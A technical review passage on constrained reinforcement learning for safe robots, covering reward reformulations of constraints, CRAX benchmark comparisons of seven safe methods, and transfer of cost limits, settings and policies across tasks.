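*A Dual Perspective of Reinforcement Learning for Imposing Policy Constraints* (De Cooman and Suykens, 2024) shows that several kinds of constraint all act as adjustable changes to the reward. It describes a policy by $p(s,a)$, the discounted share of time the policy spends in state $s$ taking action $a$. Finding the best policy becomes a *linear program*, which maximises a weighted sum subject to linear conditions. Each added constraint has its own multiplier, which changes the reward in the equivalent *dual* form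 of the program.

| Constraint | Example for the wheeled robot | Change to the reward |
|---|---|---|
| Value | An average total cost of at most 25 | A learned weight times the cost |
| Visitation density | At most 1% of its time in a doorway | A learned bonus or penalty for being there |
| Action density | Full speed at most 10% of the time when in the doorway | A learned bonus or penalty for the action, with an offset |
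| Transition | A limit on how sharply motor commands change | A separate learned weight for each state and action |

With the offset for action density, the penalty does not discourage the robot from using the doorway altogether. If training sets the penalty for full speed to 5, the offset adds back 10% of that, or 0.5, whatever the robot does in the doorway. Full speed then lowers the reward by 4.5, and any other action raises it by 0.5. A robot that uses full speed exactly 10% of the time neither gains nor loses on average.

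De Cooman and Suykens classify these constraints by the part of an episode they apply to: single states and actions, transitions from one step to the next, or whole trajectories. They prove that a constraint changes the optimal reward only if it is tight, meaning that the best policy is exactly at the limit. (Transition constraints can also change the reward for actions that the best policy never takes.)

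The classification has no task-specific terms, and it helps a designer see which limits can be combined in one algorithm. However, it leaves out methods that change the action before the robot carries it out. It also discounts later steps, so with $\gamma=0.99$ the first 100 steps make up 63% of the weight in a visitation limit. The derivations assume a finite number of states and actions. In a room with 100 squares and four actions, upper bounds on every square-action pair would need 400 learned penalties, so larger problems require a neural network to approximate them. De Cooman and Suykens tested their algorithm in two environments, chosen because the results were easy to interpret.

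### Measurement and inclusion in one table

None of these classifications sorts methods by both how they measure a violation and how they include the limit in training. *Constraints as Rewards* lists multipliers, penalties, terminations and actions restricted to a tangent space, but doesn't sort them by how they measure a violation.

The table below is an informal attempt to combine the two, with examples from earlier sections and one new case. *Hierarchical RL-MPC for Demand Response Scheduling* (2025), which is about shifting a plant's electricity use over time, applies a fixed penalty proportional to the size of a violation. For requirements that matter only at the end of an episode, the penalty starts at a chosen time before the end and grows with the square of the violation. For example, if a tank had to be full by midnight, the penalty for an unfilled tank might start at 8 p.m.

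| How the limit enters | Yes/no signal | Size of the violation | Signal before the violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed penalty | Yoo and colleagues' constant penalty | *Hierarchical RL-MPC for Demand Response Scheduling* | Hao's proximity penalty |
| Multiplier | PPO-Lagrangian in Safety Gym | The multiplier method with CRAX's cylindrical zones | PPO-Lagrangian with the approach cost |
| Constrained update | CPO in Safety Gym | – | CPO with the AutoCost cost |
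| Cut-off reward | Ending all reward at any violation | CaT | – |
| Changed actions | Replacement with a verified set of safe states | – | Barrier filters, ATACOM |
| Budget in the state | *Saute RL* in the MASE comparison | – | – |

A combination marked with a dash may still be possible, though some combinations make little sense. For example, a working filter prevents every violation, so there is no violation size to measure.

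The table also helps predict problems with units. These problems affect a multiplier applied to the size of a violation but not one applied to a yes/no signal. CaT's rescaling avoids them, and *Phase-Gated Constrained Reinforcement Learning* gives this as a main reason for choosing it.

But the table doesn't reliably predict performance. The approach cost and the AutoCost cost are in the same column, yet He and colleagues rejected the approach cost because it reduced CPO's reward too much.

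Terms such as "hard" and "soft" can also describe either a limit or how it is enforced. Liu and colleagues call a constraint soft if its limit is above the lowest possible cost, so a limit of zero is hard. In *Learning Safety-Constrained Whole-Body Loco-Manipulation for Lunar Surface Operations*, a constraint is hard if any violation removes all later reward. A limit of zero enforced by a multiplier is hard in the first sense but not the second, and a trained agent may still break it.

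### Mathematical generality and practical transfer

Two constraints can allow the same policies and still be very different to train with. Under the 2024 survey's definition, a limit in centimetres can be transformed into the same limit in millimetres, but that change of units can greatly change how a multiplier behaves. Theorems about feasible sets don't cover step sizes, noise or how often an agent has to enter a hazard before it learns to avoid it.

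A general formulation also requires knowledge of the task to set the cost and the threshold. The generalised safe exploration problem has the same form for a kitchen robot and a Mars rover, but someone has to define harm for each. MASE also needs a cost that its model can predict with a known error bound, and Wachi and colleagues say such bounds are very hard to obtain in general.

Wachi and colleagues expect algorithms for the two general formulations to be promising in the long run, because per-step limits are easier to handle than limits on the total, in both theory and practice. This is plausible when the agent can observe its remaining budget. But a general algorithm may perform worse on a particular case than one built for that case.

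These classifications are based on proofs, reviews of the literature and a few small experiments. A direct test would use a classification to rank several methods for a new task before training any of them, then check whether the ranking was right. None of the work described here did this.

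## Which parts of a design carry over to new tasks

A company that has trained a safe warehouse robot and now needs one for a hospital will want to reuse as much of the design as it can. It could keep the cost function, the limit, the inclusion method, the method's settings or the trained policy, and successful reuse means something different for each.

| What the designer keeps | What the designer does again | What would count as success |
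|---|---|---|
| Cost function | Choose a limit and train a policy | A policy with a low cost also does little harm by a separate measure |
| Cost limit | Train a policy | The number still stands for an acceptable amount of harm |
| Inclusion method | Tune its settings and train a policy | The policy meets the limit and earns about as much as any other method's would |
| Settings | Train a policy | The same, with no further tuning |
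| Trained policy | Nothing, or some further training | The policy meets the limit from the start, or breaks it less than a new policy would while learning |

One part of a design can carry over to new tasks without the others. For example, the cost function that AutoCost found by search worked in several environments, but a new policy had to be trained for each one.

### Seven methods on eight tasks

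The CRAX experiments mainly test whether methods and settings carry over, because each task has its own cost and nearly every run trains a new policy. Tomilin and colleagues compared seven safe methods and ordinary PPO on eight tasks at three levels of difficulty, with ten random seeds and a cost limit of 25. Each method kept the same settings throughout. Higher levels make a task harder in one main way. For example, the arm in Reach has to avoid 4, 7 and then 10 hazards, and the ceiling in Height drops from 1.30 m to 1.00 m.

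Earlier sections described six of the methods. The seventh, CRPO, has no penalty weight. If the estimated cost is within the limit, it takes a step to improve reward. Otherwise, it takes a step to reduce cost.

The table shows how many of the eight tasks each method completed with an average cost below 25. The fifth column repeats the count across all 24 combinations of task and level, with the limit raised to 27. The last column shows how often each method had the highest reward among the methods with an average cost below 25.

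| Method | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | At most 27 (of 24) | Best safe reward (of 24) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, which ignores cost | 2 | 1 | 0 | 3 | 2 |
| Fixed penalty | 7 | 3 | 2 | 12 | 1 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 7 | 8 | 8 | 24 | 2 |
| PPO with a PID multiplier | 8 | 4 | 7 | 24 | 1 |
| Budget in the state | 3 | 2 | 1 | 6 | 1 |
| P3O | 5 | 6 | 6 | 21 | 8 |
| FOCOPS | 6 | 7 | 7 | 23 | 6 |
| CRPO | 6 | 5 | 3 | 21 | 3 |

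No method did best everywhere. The fixed penalty carried over worst to harder levels. On the Goal task, the same penalty weight gave average costs of 10, 50 and 88 as difficulty rose. PPO-Lagrangian adjusted its weight and exceeded the cost limit only once, with a cost of 25.3.

Many of the other failures were just as small. The PID version was safe on every task at level 1 and on half the tasks at level 2, but its four failures there had costs between 25.2 and 26.5. With a limit of 27, both multiplier methods would count as safe on every task. The fixed penalty's failures were much larger, so the looser limit would not help it.

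Meeting the limit often left PPO-Lagrangian with little reward. At level 3, it earned 7 on Goal, where P3O earned 56 within the limit, and 6 on Push, where FOCOPS earned 41. Constraint handling may not explain all of this. On Goal at level 2, PPO earned 30 while ignoring cost, and FOCOPS earned 73 within the limit. Adding a limit can't raise the best possible reward, so PPO must have learned that task poorly, and PPO-Lagrangian is built on PPO. (P3O is too, however, and it earned 64.)

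The best method at one level was often not the best at the next. On Goal, the method with the highest safe reward changed from PPO-Lagrangian to FOCOPS to P3O as the level rose. Push and Lift were the only tasks where the same method was best at all three levels. The best method at level 1 was also the best at level 2 on three of the eight tasks.

Some of these wins also mean little. P3O won the hardest version of Lift with a reward of only 0.1, because no safe method learned to walk with four feet restricted. PPO had the best safe reward on two tasks, as many as PPO-Lagrangian, because it met the limit on them without any constraint handling.

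Tomilin and colleagues observe that some methods suit certain constraints. FOCOPS did best on Goal, Push and Reach but badly when a robot had to walk forward. On the easiest Pathway task it earned 877, compared with P3O's 9,137. The method with the budget in its state met the limit on Reach and on the first two levels of Pathway, but on most other tasks it behaved much like PPO. The type of constraint may not be the cause of these differences, because the robot changes along with it. Goal, Push and Circle all use the Point robot, while the walking tasks use a humanoid, a six-legged robot or a two-legged walker.

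The methods also differed during training in ways that their final policies don't show. At level 1, P3O learned faster than both multiplier methods on five of the eight tasks, but it usually broke the limit more. On the humanoid's speed-limit task, it exceeded the limit by more than 25 on average over training, although its final policy was safe. The PID version had fewer violations than PPO-Lagrangian on every task where either had any, using the same three controller settings each time. This is better evidence for the PID method than the mixed results reported earlier.

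### What happens to the limit

The cost limit of 25 was much stricter on some tasks than on others. At level 1, PPO had an average cost of 15 on Pathway and 20 on Height, so it already met the limit. Its cost was 228 on Push and 1,153 on the humanoid's speed-limit task, so a policy had to cut those costs by 89% and 98%, respectively, to meet the limit.

Episode lengths also differ, from 200 steps in Reach to 2,000 in the speed-limit task. If an unsafe step counts the same in both, the same limit allows ten times the share of unsafe steps in Reach, so it is a weaker safety requirement there.

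Tomilin and colleagues also ran PPO-Lagrangian with limits of 15 and 35, and it adapted to the new limits on every task. Tightening the limit by 10 reduced reward much more than loosening it by 10 increased it.

There is a simple reason to expect this pattern. Let $R(d)$ be the highest average reward possible under a limit $d$ on average cost. At the start of each episode, an agent could toss a coin to choose between the best policy for a limit of 15 and the best policy for 35. Its average cost would be at most 25, and its average reward would be halfway between the two. The best policy for 25 must do at least as well, so

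$$R(25) \ge \frac{R(15)+R(35)}{2}, \quad\text{which means}\quad R(25)-R(15) \ge R(35)-R(25).$$

The first 10 units of extra cost therefore add at least as much reward as the next 10. The argument applies to any limit on average cost, but it assumes the best possible policies, which training may not find.

### What happens to the settings

Tomilin and colleagues changed the algorithms' settings one at a time on Goal, Push and Reach at level 1. On Goal and Push, PPO-Lagrangian, its PID version and FOCOPS kept the average cost within about 1.5 of the limit under nearly every setting, so safety on these two tasks was not very sensitive to tuning. One exception was a PID controller with a tenth of the usual proportional gain, which let the cost on Goal rise to 28.3.

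Reward was much more sensitive, mostly to settings unrelated to safety. PPO has a *clip* setting that limits how much each update can change the policy. Lowering it from 0.3 to 0.1 raised PPO-Lagrangian's reward on Push from 25 to 81, with almost no change in cost. FOCOPS, which has no clip setting, earned 50 in the same set of experiments. The main comparison used 0.3, which made FOCOPS appear much better than PPO-Lagrangian on Push.

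The lower clip setting carried over well, helping all three PPO-based methods on all three tasks. The *entropy coefficient*, which sets the size of an agent's bonus for varying its actions, didn't carry over between methods. On Push, raising it from 0.005 to 0.02 increased PPO-Lagrangian's reward from 25 to 70 but reduced FOCOPS's reward from 50 to 29.

CRAX's version of P3O raises its penalty weight while the agent is over the limit, and the best rate of increase seemed to depend on the task. On Push, multiplying the weight by 1.05 at each increase gave a reward of 63, compared with 29 for a factor of 1.3. On Reach, a factor of 1.05 gave a reward of 40 and exceeded the limit, while a factor of 1.3 gave 68 and met it.

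These sweeps used only three seeds, which makes moderate differences hard to trust. In a separate analysis with 20 seeds, Tomilin and colleagues found that the 95% confidence interval around each method's average was about ±90% of that average with two seeds, ±40% with three and ±22% with five. Push and Reach were also the two tasks where three seeds gave misleadingly narrow intervals, because the first runs happened to give similar results.

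With its default settings, P3O averaged 31 on Reach over three runs in one sweep and 99 over ten runs in the main comparison, which shows how uncertain these averages can be. All five methods in that sweep scored lower on Reach than in the main comparison, so the gap may not be due to chance alone. The tripled reward on Push from a lower clip setting is probably real, since it appeared in three methods, but the evidence on P3O's rate of increase is much weaker.

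### Starting from an earlier policy

A designer can also keep a trained policy and train it further. Tomilin and colleagues tried two ways of doing this on four of the level 3 tasks. The *curriculum* trained an agent on levels 1, 2 and 3 in turn. *Safety transfer* trained PPO on level 3 with no limit for half of the steps, then continued training its policy with a safe method for the other half. Both used the same total amount of data as direct training.

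| Task at level 3 | Curriculum | Starting from an unconstrained policy |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | No improvement | No improvement |
| Reach | Improved every method except the PID version | Every method except FOCOPS broke the limit |
| Pathway | Improved performance | Improved performance |
| Height | Improved performance | No improvement |

Safety transfer helped on Pathway because direct training had produced overly cautious agents that left much of their cost budget unused. An agent that could already walk was able to use more of that budget. On Reach, the unconstrained policy was a bad starting point, perhaps because the arm had learned to sweep straight through the hazards. *Robust Transfer of Safety-Constrained Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Zubia, Simão and Jansen, 2025) is related work on reusing safe agents.

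In both experiments, the robot and the type of task stayed the same. Safety transfer also kept the same level, so it shows whether skill learned without a limit is useful once a limit is added, but it provides little evidence about new tasks.

### One policy for many limits

PPO-Lagrangian needs new training for each limit on safety costs. A delivery company might prefer a single policy that drives more cautiously when a building is full than at night. *Constraint-Conditioned Policy Optimization for Versatile Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Yao, Liu and colleagues, 2023) trains policies that take the limit as an input, so an operator can change it without retraining.

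The main difficulty is to predict future reward and cost under limits that the agent never trained with. Their method splits each prediction into two lists of numbers and multiplies them together:

$$Q(s,a \mid d) = \psi(s,a)\cdot z(d).$$

The list $\psi$ describes the state and action, and the list $z$ depends only on the limit. An agent trained with limits of 40 and 60 can therefore reuse what it knows about states and actions for a limit of 50, and only has to estimate $z$. The method then calculates an ideal policy, with its own multiplier, for each of many limits and trains one network to imitate all of these policies. The ideal policies have the same form as in FOCOPS.

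Yao and colleagues collected data with limits of 20, 40 and 60, then tested 13 limits from 10 to 70. They compared the method with two simpler designs. One gives an ordinary multiplier method the limit as an extra input. The other trains a separate policy for each of the three limits in the data and blends their actions. For a limit of 50, it averages the actions of the policies for 40 and 60, and for a limit of 10, it extrapolates by taking 1.5 times the action of the policy for 20 minus 0.5 times that of the policy for 40.

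The table gives the average amount by which cost exceeded the limit, followed by average reward, for the ten limits not used in training. The multiplier method is SAC-Lagrangian, and the blended policies come from TRPO-Lagrangian.

| Task | Yao and colleagues' method | Limit as an extra input | Blended policies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ball, Circle | 0.8, 699 | 6.3, 767 | 5.6, 699 |
| Car, Circle | 1.5, 402 | 12.7, 331 | 9.1, 461 |
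| Drone, Circle | 0.5, 626 | 15.0, 699 | 7.2, 292 |
| Drone, Run | 0.3, 456 | 10.0, 355 | 60.4, 464 |
| Ant, Run | 3.3, 660 | 7.8, 626 | 0.0, 605 |

Blending did especially badly on Drone Run. Yao and colleagues attribute this kind of failure to the drones' complicated dynamics, and it makes sense that averaging two good sets of rotor commands may not give a good one. Training six policies instead of three only reduced the average excess across the ball, car and drone tasks from 16.7 to 12.5, compared with 0.7 for the new method with three limits.

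The split prediction seems to matter most. Without it, the average excess on unfamiliar limits rose from 0.5 to 7.7 on the drone's Circle task and from 3.3 to 12.0 for the ant. These averages cover ten limits, but an operator uses one at a time. An average excess of 3.3 could mean 3.3 at every limit, or 33 at one and none at the other nine.

Yao and colleagues also prove that the violation at a limit not used in training shrinks as the number of training limits grows. The proof assumes that the prediction splits in this way and that $z$ is close to a polynomial in the limit. Neither assumption is easy to check on a real robot. The robot, the task and the cost function never change, so the method can adjust a design to a new limit but can't move it to another task.

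### New goals, old hazards

*Safety-Constrained Policy Transfer with Successor Features* (Feng, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) covers the opposite case, in which the rewards change between tasks but the robot's dynamics stay the same. Its method, SFT-CoP, keeps every policy the agent has learned and estimates how well each would do on the new task.

An agent can quickly evaluate an old policy on a new task if it predicts events, such as button presses, separately from their value. Suppose it predicts that, on average, the old policy will press a safe button twice, press a risky button once and spend 5 steps in a trap. If the buttons are worth 1 and 4 points, the policy is worth 6. If a new task makes them worth 3 points each, the same policy is worth 9, and the expected number of steps in the trap is still 5. The agent can work out both the new value and the time in the trap without trying the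 new task. These predictions of future events are called *successor features*.

At each step, the agent considers every available action and every old policy it could follow afterwards, and picks the action with the highest

$$Q_r(s,a) - \lambda\,Q_c(s,a).$$

The multiplier $\lambda$ can't simply come from an old task, for the same reason that a fixed penalty weight doesn't carry over. SFT-CoP therefore estimates a new one from the old policies:

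1. Start with $\lambda = 0$.
2. Find the old policy with the highest expected reward minus $\lambda$ times its expected cost.
3. Raise $\lambda$ if that policy is over the limit and lower it if it is under.
4. Repeat with smaller and smaller changes.

(The printed update uses expected reward in step 3 where it should use expected cost, which is probably a slip.)

In the earlier shortcut example, two old policies are enough, one that takes the shortcut and one that avoids it. When the gain from the shortcut rises from 3 to 10, these steps raise $\lambda$ from 1.5 to 5. The calculation requires no training on the new task, but some mixture of the old policies has to meet the limit. If every old policy exceeds the limit, $\lambda$ rises without bound.

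Feng and colleagues tested SFT-CoP on 128 grid tasks in sequence, on a simulated arm with four goals for training and eight for testing, and on four Safety Gym tasks. SFT-CoP generally had the fewest failures among the methods that reuse old policies. The other methods either subtracted cost from reward or penalised variation in the return. On the grid, fixing $\lambda$ at 0 or 1 caused more failures than estimating it.

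In another test, the agent kept the estimated multiplier but could no longer choose among old policies. It was about as safe as before but earned less reward. Its safety seems to come mainly from the multiplier, and the extra reward from reusing several policies.

Methods that learned each task from scratch, including CPO, did much worse. But Feng and colleagues gave each arm task only 100,000 steps, and CPO needed about 350,000 to learn a safe policy there. So the comparison shows that reuse reduces the training needed, but not that it leads to better final policies.

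The new tasks were also similar to the old ones. The unsafe regions for the arm never moved, and the Safety Gym tasks differed only in how many points each of two buttons was worth. An agent that had memorised where the hazards were could have stayed safe in every new Safety Gym task.

### Changes in mass, friction and gravity

A delivery robot can also become unsafe while its task stays the same, for example when someone mops the floor. A shield that predicts where each action will lead may then allow an action that ends in a hazard. Kwon and colleagues designed a shield that updates its predictions as the robot moves.

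The shield predicts the next state as a weighted sum of functions learned in advance:

$$\hat s_{t+1} = \sum_{i=1}^{k} b_i\, g_i(s_t,a_t).$$

The functions $g_i$ describe different ways the robot might respond to an action, and they stay fixed after initial training. The weights $b_i$ come from fitting the formula to the robot's recent movements. On a slippery floor, the fit gives different weights. The shield and the policy both use these immediately, and no network needs retraining.

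When the robot is near a hazard, the policy proposes several actions. If the safety measure is the clearance, the shield scores each one as

$$\text{score} = \hat z_{t+1} - 2\Gamma_t,$$

where $\hat z_{t+1}$ is the predicted clearance and $\Gamma_t$ is an error allowance. The allowance grows when recent predictions have been poor. If an action should leave the robot 0.15 m from a hazard and the allowance is 0.05 m, the score is 0.05 and the action passes. If the floor becomes slippery and the allowance rises to 0.10 m, the score falls to −0.05 and the shield rejects the same action. The robot then takes one of the actions with the highest positive scores, or the least bad action if none is positive.

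Kwon and colleagues combined the shield with a training term that discourages actions with high future cost. They tested it on the Point and Car robots, with four tasks each and three seeds. During training, gravity, damping, mass, inertia and friction each varied between 0.3 and 1.7. For the final tests, they used values from 0.15 to 0.3 and from 1.7 to 2.5 and added more obstacles. The combined method was consistently among the best at balancing reward and safety. CPO and the method with a budget in its state also had few violations, but they got less reward. The rival methods had the advantage of receiving the true values of the hidden parameters.

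The shield had to examine the proposed actions in 7% to 29% of steps, and episodes took 5% to 45% longer to run. The shield also needed 1,000 recorded episodes to learn its functions before the policy began training.

The shield limits how often unsafe steps occur but does not rule them out. If predictions exceed their error allowance at most 2% of the time, and a safe action is always available, the long-run share of unsafe steps is at most 2%. In a 1,000-step episode, 2% is 20 unsafe steps, close to the customary limit of 25, although training in these experiments used a limit of zero. The bound is higher when some steps have no safe action.

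This design assumes that the cost function still applies after the change. That is reasonable if the floor becomes wet, since the robot should still avoid the same places. It wouldn't hold if the robot started carrying something that could cause a new kind of harm, such as hot soup.

### A safety layer for several algorithms

*GenSafe* (Zhou, Xie and colleagues, 2024) presents an add-on that works with many safe learning algorithms. It is designed for early training, when an agent has too little data to predict cost well.

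GenSafe compresses the robot's states and actions into a much smaller set and records the safety cost of each compressed combination. It can then use similar actions to estimate the safety cost of one the robot has never tried. If the algorithm proposes an action that seems likely to break the safety limit, immediately or later, GenSafe changes it to one more likely to comply. Zhou and colleagues report that GenSafe improved safety across several algorithms and benchmark tasks, especially early in training, while task performance stayed satisfactory.

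GenSafe builds a new compressed model for every task, so only the procedure carries over. It learns entirely from the data that training produces anyway, which is an advantage over an earlier safety layer that needed a new set of recordings before each task. But GenSafe can't prevent the first violations, because they happen before it has any data.

It also assumes that states which look alike after compression are about equally safe. If compression kept a wheeled robot's position but lost its speed, a robot parked 20 cm from a pillar would look the same as one racing towards it. Whether that happens depends on the task, so a designer still has to check for each new task.

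### Why tests within one benchmark can flatter a design

The tasks in a benchmark family have a lot in common, and a design can depend on the common parts without anyone noticing.

In the Safety Gym tasks that Feng and colleagues used, 64 of the robot's 77 inputs come from a simulated distance sensor. The sensor covers 16 directions separately for each of four kinds of object, so the robot never has to work out whether something is a trap or a wall. A cost or policy that uses these inputs can move easily between tasks in the family. On a real robot, a separate program would have to recognise the traps first, and none of these transfer tests includes that program's mistakes.

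CRAX gives some idea of what happens when the sensors change. Tomilin and colleagues trained four methods on camera images instead of the usual readings. On Goal, Push and Circle, every method earned less reward, and the limit was harder to meet. On the other five tasks, none of the methods, including ordinary PPO, learned anything useful from images. These agents trained on images from the start, and a policy that had to switch sensors would probably do worse.

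Hazard shapes cause a similar problem. Kwon and colleagues added more obstacles from the same simulator in their final tests. Such tests show whether a robot can handle crowding, but not how it would deal with unfamiliar hazards, such as a cable on the floor or an open drawer at head height.

When tasks share a cost scale, a method's settings can look more general than they are, because the right step size for a multiplier depends on the units of the cost. If every task in a family counts unsafe steps and has a limit of 25, one step size may work on all of them but fail on a new task that measures contact force in newtons. CRAX is a better test of this than most, because some of its costs are graded and typical rewards range from under 20 on Lift to about 10,000 on Pathway.

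Results may also depend on the simulator. Tomilin and colleagues checked this by training PPO-Lagrangian on nearly the same task in CRAX and Safety-Gymnasium, with an ant that had to stay below 2.62 m/s. In both, the reward reached about 3,000 and the cost fluctuated around 25. The agent in CRAX reached that reward after about 1 million steps, compared with 1.9 million in Safety-Gymnasium, and overshot the limit less. The two versions used different contact physics and PPO implementations, so the similar results are encouraging evidence that the method's behaviour doesn't depend on one simulator. But they cover only one task, and the researchers trained a new policy in each simulator, so they don't show that a trained policy could transfer between the two.

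The CRAX experiments and the studies by Yao, Feng and Kwon and their colleagues all took place in simulation. Some policies described earlier, such as the one trained with CaT for a four-legged robot, moved from a simulator to a real machine, but they performed the same task they had trained for.

CRAX's Goal, Push and Circle tasks each work with four robots, but the main comparison used only the Point robot for them. Running the same task with all four would show whether a method such as FOCOPS suits a type of constraint or only a type of robot.
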